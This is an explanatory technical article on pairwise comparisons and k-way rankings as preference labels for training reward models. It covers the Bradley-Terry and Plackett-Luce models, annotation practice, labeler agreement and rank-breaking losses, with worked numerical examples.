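# Pairwise Comparisons and K-Way Rankings as Preference Labels for Language Models

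## What preference labels are and how a reward model learns from them

A preference label records which of several language model outputs a person judged better. Developers collect these labels because many qualities they want in a model, such as tact or clarity, are easy to recognize but very hard to write as a formula. Training a model with these labels is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

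*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Training on 5,000 labels changed the style in which a model continued passages from books, and people preferred the new continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the stage that shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. For tasks with checkable answers, developers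 have a newer kind of training that rewards correct answers directly.

### From a prompt to a trained model

The process usually starts with a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. Developers take a prompt and sample two or more responses to it. A response is one output of the model to a given prompt, and because the model picks its words with some randomness, the same prompt yields different responses.
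2. A labeler, usually a paid contractor and sometimes another AI model, compares the responses and records a preference.
3. Developers train a reward model on these labels. This is a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should be higher for responses that labelers would prefer. It is typically a copy of a language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a score where the old layer predicted the next word.
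4. The language model writes responses to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in this way, with labelers ranking four to nine responses at a time. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

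People judge outputs in the second step. In the fourth, the reward model replaces them and scores far more outputs than they did. Ziegler and colleagues had 5,000 labels for a style task and ran two million training episodes against the resulting reward model. Training therefore repeats any error in the reward model many times. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows the result in a summarizer. The harder training pushed it toward high scores, the further people's actual preferences fell below the predicted ones, until higher scores went to summaries people liked less.

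Developers keep this in check with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the language model maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $r$ is the reward model's score. The model in training gives the response probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the starting model gives it probability $\rho(y \mid x)$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model.

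Some methods skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the labels, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This method, DPO, also needs no reinforcement learning, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes its objective as the foundation of modern preference training. DPO uses the same labels and makes the same assumption about how they arise, so the choice of label format matters for DPO too.

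### Four label formats

Suppose a model produces four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and -2. The true reward is the score that a perfect reward model would give. Nobody observes it, and the labels are the only evidence about it. A labeler who reads all four responses would put them in the order A, B, C, D. Four responses form six pairs, and the label format the developer chooses determines how many of those pairs are ordered in the training data.

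| Format | Question to the labeler | Label | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of A and B is better? | A over B | 1 |
| k-way ranking (here k = 4) | What is the order from best to worst? | A, B, C, D | All 6 |
| Best-of-k choice (here k = 4) | Which is best? | A | 3: A over B, C and D |
| Best-worst scaling | Which is best and which is worst? | A best, D worst | 5: all except B against C |

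The last three are listwise labels, meaning any label on three or more responses at once. Another listwise label is the top-m ranking, in which the labeler orders only the best m responses, say A and then B, and leaves the rest unordered.

No format in the table records how far apart the responses are. D is well below C, while B is only a little below A, yet the full ranking would be the same if D's reward were -0.1. Some teams separately ask labelers how strong their preference is. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language model, labelers chose between two responses and then marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to drop these strength ratings before training and keep only which response won.

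In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores instead of comparisons and found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To learn from the label "A over B", a developer needs some assumption that connects labels to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who presented it in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers A to B as

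$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5 and large positive numbers to values close to 1. Christiano and colleagues liken the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. In the running example, A leads B by 1, so A wins with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and about 27 labels in 100 would favor B. A beats C with probability 0.88 and D with probability 0.98.

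The reward model starts out with poor guesses at these rewards. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing a loss over all labeled pairs. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

with the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores A one point above B and the labeler did prefer A, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. Equal scores would have cost 0.693. Had the labeler picked B, the same one-point lead for A would have cost 1.313.

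The loss on a label for A keeps shrinking as A's lead $d$ grows, so training only on labels for A would keep widening the gap. Disagreement among labelers stops this. As $d$ increases, the loss on each label for A falls at the rate $1 - \sigma(d)$, and the loss on each label for B rises at the rate $\sigma(d)$. With 73 labels for A and 27 for B, the two effects balance where $\sigma(d) = 0.73$, or $d \approx 1$, the true difference. The reward model can therefore use how often labelers disagree to recover the size of the difference, which no single label contains.

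Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels for one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots. On that leaderboard, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average, which is plenty to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate $N$ separate scores. The reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text. If labelers keep rejecting responses that ramble, it can give a low score to a rambling response that no labeler has seen.

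Sun and colleagues also explain what the formula assumes about people. One way to derive it is to assume that each labeler perceives the true reward of each response plus a personal bias and always picks the response with the higher total, and that the difference between the biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a slightly different model, developed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

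Either way, the assumption is an approximation. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the choice is obvious. That adjustment would lower A's chance against D from 0.98 to 0.93. The broad pattern does appear in data, though. On its own test set, the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with labelers on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better" and on 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Some of that drop comes from the labels, which are close to coin flips when two responses are nearly equal. Even a perfect reward model would match only 73% of labels on A against B.

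### Only differences in reward count

Adding 10 to every reward in the example gives A, B, C and D rewards of 12, 11, 10 and 8. A still leads B by 1 and wins with probability 0.73, and every loss stays the same. Comparisons between these responses therefore can't determine which set of rewards is right, however many are collected. Doubling the rewards, by contrast, widens A's lead over B to 2 and raises its probability of winning to 0.88.

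The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences, and also the same best language model under the penalized objective given earlier. DPO relies on this because rewriting the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities introduces a term that takes a great deal of computation. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards.

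The labels don't determine the reward scale's zero point, so developers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that example answers written by labelers scored 0 on average, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs. Without a fixed zero point, a label also doesn't show whether a response is good in absolute terms. Lambert points out that the preferred response is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. For example, A could rank first even if all four answers were bad.

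### Many prompts or many responses per prompt

Collecting human labels takes time and money. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained open reward models, labeling one pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labeled pairs a week. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 14,000 to 100,000 pairs.

Suppose labelers have time to read 1,200 responses. A developer could show them 600 prompts with two responses each, which yields 600 comparisons, or have them rank four responses for each of 300 prompts, which yields 1,800 comparisons, six per prompt. Ranking produces more comparisons from the same number of responses, but it covers half as many prompts, and the six comparisons from one prompt contain heavily overlapping information. Putting four responses in order also takes more thought than choosing between two.

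Developers have used both pairs and larger sets. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four responses at a time and asked for the best, reasoning that a labeler then has to read and understand the prompt only once for four responses. The *Llama 2* team used pairs, mainly to cover as wide a range of prompts as possible, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

Few studies test the trade-off directly, and they hold different things fixed. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports on reward models for mathematics, trained on up to 11,000 questions with up to 40 sampled solutions each. At equal training-set size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. That favors the *Llama 2* choice, but the comparison did not account for the labeling time saved by reading each prompt only once. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) fixed a labeling budget, measured in simulated pairwise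 comparisons, but for test sets rather than training sets. It examined how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the quality of the outputs it leads to. More responses per prompt improved the prediction when the reward model simply picked the best of several outputs, though the gains faded quickly on small budgets. More responses gave no significant advantage when PPO trained a language model against the reward model.

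*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) bases the number of candidates per label on which resource is scarce. When people do the labeling and labels are few, it recommends showing more candidates for each label, since picking the best of several is much easier than ranking them all. When an AI judge labels cheaply, generating the candidates becomes the main expense, and the budget is better spent on more labels with fewer candidates each.

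## How rankings are collected from people and how reliable they are

The best-known projects have shown labelers anywhere from two to nine responses at a time, mostly for practical reasons.

### What projects have asked for

Ziegler and colleagues hired the company Scale AI to pick the best of four model outputs, and gave it written instructions and about 100 examples they had labeled themselves. For summaries, some labelers seem to have checked for sentences copied from the source text as a quick test of accuracy, and the trained models ended up mostly copying.

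An OpenAI team with some of the same members studied summaries again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, this time asking labelers to compare pairs. The team traced the earlier trouble to a mismatch between the quality researchers wanted and what labelers judged. To fix it, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept checking whether labelers agreed with them. These changes had little to do with the number of options labelers compared.

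For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead had labelers rank four to nine responses to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so their 33,000 training prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. The labelers were about 40 contractors. Candidates took a screening test that included ranking responses, and the team looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers. To save money, it collected only one person's label for most comparisons.

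The *Llama 2* project collected pairs to get a greater variety of prompts. Labelers wrote each prompt and then compared responses from two versions of the model. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) gives some reason to doubt the choice of pairs. The experiment kept the total number of annotated responses fixed while varying the number per prompt from two to four, so more responses per prompt meant fewer prompts. GPT-4, acting as judge, favored the models trained with more responses per prompt. However, this result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and an AI judge, and *Does RLHF Scale?* found the opposite for reward models in mathematics.

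OpenAssistant, an open project run by volunteers, asked contributors to rank two or more replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset with over 13,500 contributors. The collection settings it lists allow at most two replies per message, so a ranking under those settings is a pairwise comparison, but the settings changed during the project.

Recent human preference datasets still use both small and large sets of responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 pairs collected for NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair, choosing among six answers from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better" or rejecting both responses as invalid. Over 6,400 people took part, including engineers for code and people with relevant degrees for science questions.

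Several other recent projects show more than two responses:

- *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in several countries picked the best of four responses.
- In *MM-RLHF* (2025), a dataset for models that handle images and video, over 50 annotators ranked responses from four models, or three for video.
- *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on another model that handles images, describes human rankings of several responses as training data for its reward model.
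- For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), people ranked three responses per query, but only to build a test set.

Asking people to rank responses becomes awkward with larger sets. To gather opinions on 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5, and collected pairwise preferences separately.

Leading companies publish much less about their current practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, counts about 160,000 pairs in the data Anthropic released in 2022 but finds no figures for how much the company has collected since.

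### How a labeler builds a ranking

Projects record the final ranking but not how the labeler reached it. A labeler has to read the prompt and every response, and remember their judgment of each response while reading the next. Few people can compare nine long responses at once, so a natural approach is to sort them roughly into good, middling and bad, then reread the ones that are close in quality to decide their order.

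A labeler who builds a ranking by inserting responses one at a time, using binary search to find each position, needs at most five direct comparisons for four responses and at most 21 for nine. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, which leaves at least 15 that the labeler never compares directly. The order of those pairs follows from the other judgments. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking places A above C even if the labeler never compared the two.

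Responses of nearly equal quality are the hardest to rank. In the running example, B and C differ by only one point, and a labeler may see no difference. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in such cases and dropped them before training, so a tie between B and C would leave five of the six pairs usable.

In *MM-RLHF*, when several responses were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct answer to serve as the winner. When several were equally good, they put deliberate errors into one to create a loser. Both methods produce a label for a prompt that would otherwise give none. However, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, citing several studies, reports that reward models trained on artificially inserted errors tend to learn the traces of the editing and often generalize poorly.

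Teams can also avoid close calls by choosing responses that differ more. Wang and colleagues drew the two responses in each pair from different models, and the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* filtered out responses too similar in wording or meaning before people ranked them. In Community Alignment, the model wrote three of the first four responses under instructions to make them differ, because ordinary samples were too alike to reveal what different people wanted. Responses that differ more are easier to label, but the reward model may later have to distinguish between much more similar ones. During reinforcement learning, it scores many outputs from a single model, and Ziegler and colleagues found that such outputs are often similar enough that careful labelers disagree about them.

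### Interface, instructions and display order

In the InstructGPT interface, labelers first rated each response on its own, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then placed all the responses in columns from best to worst. The *MM-RLHF* annotators also scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics before ranking. Scoring first makes it harder to skip a response and gives annotators a rough order to start from. However, scoring adds time, and a hasty early score may carry over into the final ranking.

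OpenAssistant volunteers ranked replies by dragging them into order. Under the guidelines, they were to read every reply, not rank by length, and place an honest "I don't know" below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. Without a rule for "I don't know" replies, two careful labelers could rank the same replies differently because one values a confident attempt more than the other does.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes a process in which people corrected rankings suggested by the latest reward models, and it reports faster work and more consistent labels. The consistency is hard to interpret because people who start from the same suggestion will tend to agree even where it is wrong. Any mistake they leave in place also goes back into the training data for the next reward model.

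Labelers may also favor a response because it appears on the left or at the top. This is fairly easy to check with pairs. Wang and colleagues coded answers from -3 (strongly for the first response) to 3 (strongly for the second) and found an average of -0.003, so neither position had a noticeable advantage overall. Four responses can be displayed in 24 different orders, and nine can be displayed in 362,880. A developer can't show them all, but can shuffle the responses for each labeler so that no response always gets a favored position.

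The company managing the labelers may also affect their ratings. In the same dataset, annotators from Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, with ratings clustering around -2 and 2. Those from a second company, Translated, hedged more, and their ratings clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train annotators differently, although Translated's annotators also had different prompts, which may have been easier. Strength ratings from different companies may therefore not be comparable.

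### Why a single ranking cannot contradict itself

When a labeler ranks responses in a single list, putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C. In separate pairwise comparisons, the labeler can still choose C over A, which creates a cycle. With four responses, the six independent answers can combine in 64 ways. Only 24 of these correspond to an order from best to worst, and the other 40 contain at least one cycle.

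Cycles don't require a confused labeler. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73 and C beats A with probability 0.12. If the three answers are independent, this cycle has probability

$$0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.119 \approx 0.064$$

The reverse cycle is equally likely, so about 13% of labelers who judged these three pairs separately would contradict themselves. For A, B and D, where D is far behind, the figure is about 2.5%. A developer can therefore use cycles to identify responses that are close in quality and labelers who are careless.

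A ranking is always consistent, even if the labeler shuffles the responses at random, so its consistency is not evidence of careful labeling. A single mistake can also affect several pairs: if a labeler misreads A, the best of four responses, and ranks it last, three of the six pairs are wrong. In separate comparisons, a labeler who misread A once might well read it correctly the next time. This is one reason why the six pairs from a ranking contain so much overlapping information.

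Contradictions can return when several people rank the same responses, because the majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose three labelers give the order A, B, C, two give B, C, A, and two give C, A, B. Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A.

OpenAssistant required three rankings per set in the settings it lists and merged them with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure designed to handle cycles in majority preferences. The method accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. If most labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and, by a smaller majority, C to A, it skips the last preference and outputs A, B, C. The merged order doesn't show that most labelers preferred C to A.

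### How often labelers agree

Published agreement rates are hard to compare because guessing succeeds more often in some formats than in others. Two people who answer at random agree on half of all pairs but on only a quarter of best-of-four choices. A standard correction is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

which gives 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. The table applies it to three OpenAI projects, assuming that random answers would be spread evenly over the options. For InstructGPT it also assumes that the published figures count pairs, since Ouyang and colleagues set them beside the earlier pairwise result.

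| Project | Who agreed with whom | Format | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Authors with each other | Best of 4 | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Authors with hired labelers, positive-tone task | Best of 4 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Authors with hired labelers, summaries | Best of 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | Pairs | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
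| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with researchers | Pairs | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labelers with each other | Rankings of 4 to 9 | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labelers with each other | Rankings of 4 to 9 | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

Researchers agreed with each other on 60% of best-of-four choices and 73% of pairs, but these rates are nearly equal after correcting for chance. Chance-corrected agreement between hired labelers and researchers changed much more, rising from 0.28 to 0.54 on summaries. The labelers had far more training and supervision by then, so the increase can't be attributed to the switch to pairs. Screening doesn't explain everything either, since the unscreened InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other slightly more than the screened ones did.

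None of these projects shows how agreement changes with $k$ when all else is equal. Ouyang and colleagues give one agreement figure for all sets of four to nine responses. Agreement on the complete order almost certainly falls as $k$ grows, because two random orders match one time in 24 for four responses and one time in 362,880 for nine. Agreement on pairs need not fall. If a model samples every response in the same way, a pair from a set of nine is on average no closer in quality than a pair from a set of two. A drop in pairwise agreement at larger $k$ would therefore point to fatigue or carelessness. A developer could check for such a drop by having two people rank some sets of each size.

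Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, 0.89, for HelpSteer3-Preference. They used a weighted version of $\kappa$ that treats "better" against "slightly better" as a minor disagreement and penalizes opposite verdicts heavily, and they removed outlying answers. Suppose five people score a pair 2, 2, 1, -1 and -3. The procedure keeps the three scores closest to each other, 2, 2 and 1, and records their rounded average, 2, which leaves out the two people who preferred the other response. If the three closest scores are more than two points apart, the team discards the pair. They credit part of the high reliability to this filtering, so 0.89 describes the cleaned dataset, not how often two people agree at first.

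Whether filtering improves a dataset depends on why people disagree. An outlying answer may come from someone who skimmed or from someone who wants something different. Community Alignment includes judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study the range of opinion on a single prompt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers reflect no settled preference, because people often make up an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgments of harm, not rankings, but they show that inconsistent answers can push the result in one direction instead of cancelling out.

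### Noise in the middle and at the bottom

Labelers are more likely to misorder responses that are close in quality, and in a large set the closest neighbors tend to be in the middle of the ranking. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among nine responses, the best leads the second by 0.55 on average, while the fifth leads the sixth by only 0.27. Even a perfectly attentive labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model would order a pair with the first gap correctly 63% of the time and a pair with the second gap 57% of the time.

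Economists have also studied whether people take less care as they work down a list. Consumers rank options such as products with different prices and features. The researcher then makes separate estimates of how much people value each feature, using their first choices, then their second choices among what remains, and so on. If people were equally careful throughout, the estimates should match. *Analysis of the Reliability of Preference Ranking Data* (Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi, 1992) found that choices at different depths were not equally reliable and led to different estimates. *Specifying and Testing Econometric Models for Rank-Ordered Data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) proposed a model in which the amount of noise can change from rank to rank. Another remedy is to use only the top few ranks.

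Extra noise of this kind would make a reward model underestimate the gaps between responses. C leads D by 2, so a careful labeler puts C first 88% of the time. If the labeler's attention drops and the noise doubles, the figure falls to 73%. A reward model that assumes constant noise would then estimate the gap as 1.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to rankings of language model responses. A consumer has little reason to think hard about the seventh-best product, but the InstructGPT labelers had to rate every response before they ranked any. The worst response can also be the easiest to place, especially if it refuses a harmless request or answers in the wrong language. Developers could test this by having two people rank the same sets of responses and measuring how often they agree at each position.

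*Why the Magic Number Seven Plus or Minus Two* (Saaty and Ozdemir, 2003) argues that people can handle only about seven options at a time. The argument concerns a decision method in which people compare every pair of options and state how many times better one is than the other. With only a few options, one bad judgment stands out and the person can correct it. Beyond about seven, each judgment affects overall consistency so little that people can't tell which one to fix.

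This is a mathematical argument about numerical comparisons, not a test of people ranking text, so it doesn't show that the nine responses in some InstructGPT tasks were too many. Labelers can also reread the responses on the screen instead of relying on memory, although a response may run to several hundred words and a tired labeler may not take the time to reread it.

### Five-way rankings in machine translation

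Machine translation researchers used rankings for years before anyone trained chatbots with them. An annual workshop, now a conference known as WMT, asks people to judge competing translation systems. In its early evaluations, annotators scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's meaning it kept. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared this scoring with ranking. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.25 for fluency, 0.23 for adequacy and 0.37 for how two translations in a ranking were ordered, with ties counted as a third possible answer.

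Ranking was the workshop's main method for about a decade. Annotators typically saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and the outputs of five systems, and ranked the outputs with ties allowed. Each ranking of five outputs gave ten pairwise comparisons.

In 2016 the organizers tried direct assessment alongside ranking. In direct assessment, an annotator sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. The two methods put the systems in much the same order, and in 2017 the organizers stopped collecting rankings. Direct assessment measured how good a translation was, whereas a ranking only placed it among the others on the screen. It also scaled better, because the number of pairs of systems grows with the square of the number of systems. The organizers could also catch careless crowd workers by including deliberately damaged translations and checking that they received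 lower scores.

The translation researchers wanted each system's average score over many sentences. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores, and the organizers could also adjust for annotators who were generally strict or lenient. A reward model has to learn which responses to the same prompt are better, often from one person's judgment, so noise in individual scores would harm it more.

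## Splitting a ranking into pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss works on one pair at a time, so a developer who has collected rankings must either split them into pairwise comparisons or use a different loss. Splitting the rankings and training on the resulting pairs is called rank breaking. Developers often do this, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

For the ranking A, B, C, D, the procedure is:

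1. Pair the top response with every response below it, which gives A over B, A over C and A over D.
2. Do the same for the second response, which gives B over C and B over D.
3. Continue down the list. The third response gives C over D, and the last has nothing below it.
4. Compute the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair and combine the results.

In general, a ranking of $k$ responses gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairs.

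### The InstructGPT loss

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model on all the pairs from each ranking. If we number a prompt's $k$ responses from best to worst, the loss for that prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_x(\theta) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)$$

The sum adds up the Bradley-Terry losses of all the pairs, and the fraction in front divides it by the number of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues write this as one formula for the whole dataset. Because $k$ varies from prompt to prompt, their formula is most naturally read as averaging $\mathcal{L}_x$ over prompts.

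Suppose the reward model already gives the four responses in the running example their true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and -2. The six losses are then:

| Pair | Difference in reward | Probability of this result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| A over D | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| B over D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| C over D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |

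They sum to 0.947 and average 0.158. The two closest pairs, A over B and B over C, make up two thirds of the total.

Training on this loss raises a response's score if the response won more of its pairs than the current scores predict, and lowers the score if it won fewer. With the true rewards, A should win 2.59 of its three pairs on average. It won all three, so this ranking raises A's score. C should win 1.27 and won only one, so its score goes down, even though the reward model already has the order right. Over many rankings these changes cancel out. More generally, Han and Xu (2023) prove in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* that the fitted scores make each item's expected average rank equal to its observed average rank.

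Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Without the division, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 pairs instead of 6. The division makes each pair from a ranking of nine count one sixth as much as a pair from a ranking of four.

Ouyang and colleagues also kept all of a prompt's pairs together in one training step, because shuffling them into the dataset separately led to overfitting. This saves computation too, since the reward model can score each of the nine responses once and reuse those scores in all 36 pairs.

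### Why the pairs are not independent

Some of the six pairs in a ranking of four responses follow from the others, and even those that don't are correlated. A labeler who likes response A more than most people do is more likely to rank it above B and also above C.

Calculating the size of this effect requires a model of whole rankings. The standard one is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, and each response's chance of being the next pick is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. In the running example, the labeler picks A first with probability 0.657, then B with probability 0.705, then C with probability 0.881. The whole ranking has probability

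$$0.657 \times 0.705 \times 0.881 = 0.408$$

Multiplying the six pair probabilities from the table, as if the comparisons were independent, gives 0.388. One reason for the mismatch is that, with these rewards, the product rule assigns about 20% of the total probability to sets of answers that contain a cycle, which no ranking can produce.

Statisticians call a product like this a composite likelihood. It multiplies the probabilities of small parts of the data as if they were independent. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) analyzes rank breaking this way. The method can still find the right rewards because each factor is correct on its own. Under Plackett-Luce, a labeler ranks A above B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ regardless of what else is in the list. Ignoring the dependence between pairs mainly affects how precise the estimates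 appear to be.

### Error bars that are too narrow

A developer who counts 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 independent observations will overstate how much the data show. For $n$ rankings, Zhao and Xia give the correct variance of the estimated rewards as approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} V H^{-1}$$

$H$ measures how sharply the total pair loss curves around the true rewards, and $V$ measures how much its gradient varies from one ranking to the next. If the pairs were independent, $V$ would equal $H$ and the formula would reduce to $H^{-1}/n$, which is what standard software reports for pairwise data.

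When all the responses have equal rewards, the correct variance is $(k+1)/3$ times the naive one. Error bars should therefore be 1.29 times as wide as the naive ones for rankings of four, and 1.83 times as wide for rankings of nine. The 6 pairs from a ranking of four give about as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine about as much as 10.8. The correction is smaller when rewards are far apart, because the outcomes are then more predictable and vary less together.

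A reward model's test accuracy should have an error bar. If a test set has 36,000 pairs from 1,000 rankings of nine responses each, the error bar should be calculated with the 1,000 rankings as the independent units. One way to do this is to resample whole rankings at random many times and measure how much the accuracy varies.

The same variance formula can be used to judge the weights in the InstructGPT loss. For responses of roughly equal quality, the estimates are most precise when each pair is weighted in proportion to $1/(k+1)$. A pair from a ranking of nine should then count half as much as a pair from a ranking of four. In the InstructGPT loss it counts one sixth as much, which gives larger rankings too little influence, while weighting all pairs equally gives them too much. A developer might still prefer equal weight per prompt, for example to keep a few prompts with many responses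 from dominating training.

Splitting rankings into pairs gives estimates almost as precise as fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings. Han and Xu simulated about 5,800 rankings of three to six items each, drawn from 200 items. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.131 with splitting and 0.124 with whole rankings, so splitting would need about 12% more rankings to be as precise.

### Which pairs recover the true rewards

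Developers can keep only some of the pairs, such as neighbors in the ranking or the best response against the worst. With some of these choices, the estimator is not consistent, meaning that it doesn't converge to the true rewards as the data grow, even if the assumed model is right. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, prove that using all pairs is consistent under Plackett-Luce, but using only adjacent pairs is not, unless all the items are equally good.

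*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives the general condition. If the training data include a comparison between a response and one ranked below it, they must include comparisons between that response and every response ranked below it, all weighted equally.

Three responses are enough to show why. Let A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Under Plackett-Luce, 1,000 labelers would produce about these rankings:

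| Ranking | Labelers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 486 |
| A, C, B | 179 |
| B, A, C | 216 |
| B, C, A | 29 |
| C, A, B | 66 |
| C, B, A | 24 |

A leads B by 1, so the ratio of wins for A to wins for B should be $e^1 \approx 2.72$. If we use all pairs, 731 labelers put A above B and 269 put B above A, which matches this ratio.

The ratio of A's wins to B's is also correct at each step of the ranking. 665 labelers picked A first and 245 picked B first. Among the 90 who picked C first, A beats B by 66 to 24. Both ratios are about 2.72, so a developer can use either group alone or combine them with any weights. The condition therefore allows a different weight for each position, but not for different pairs from the same position.

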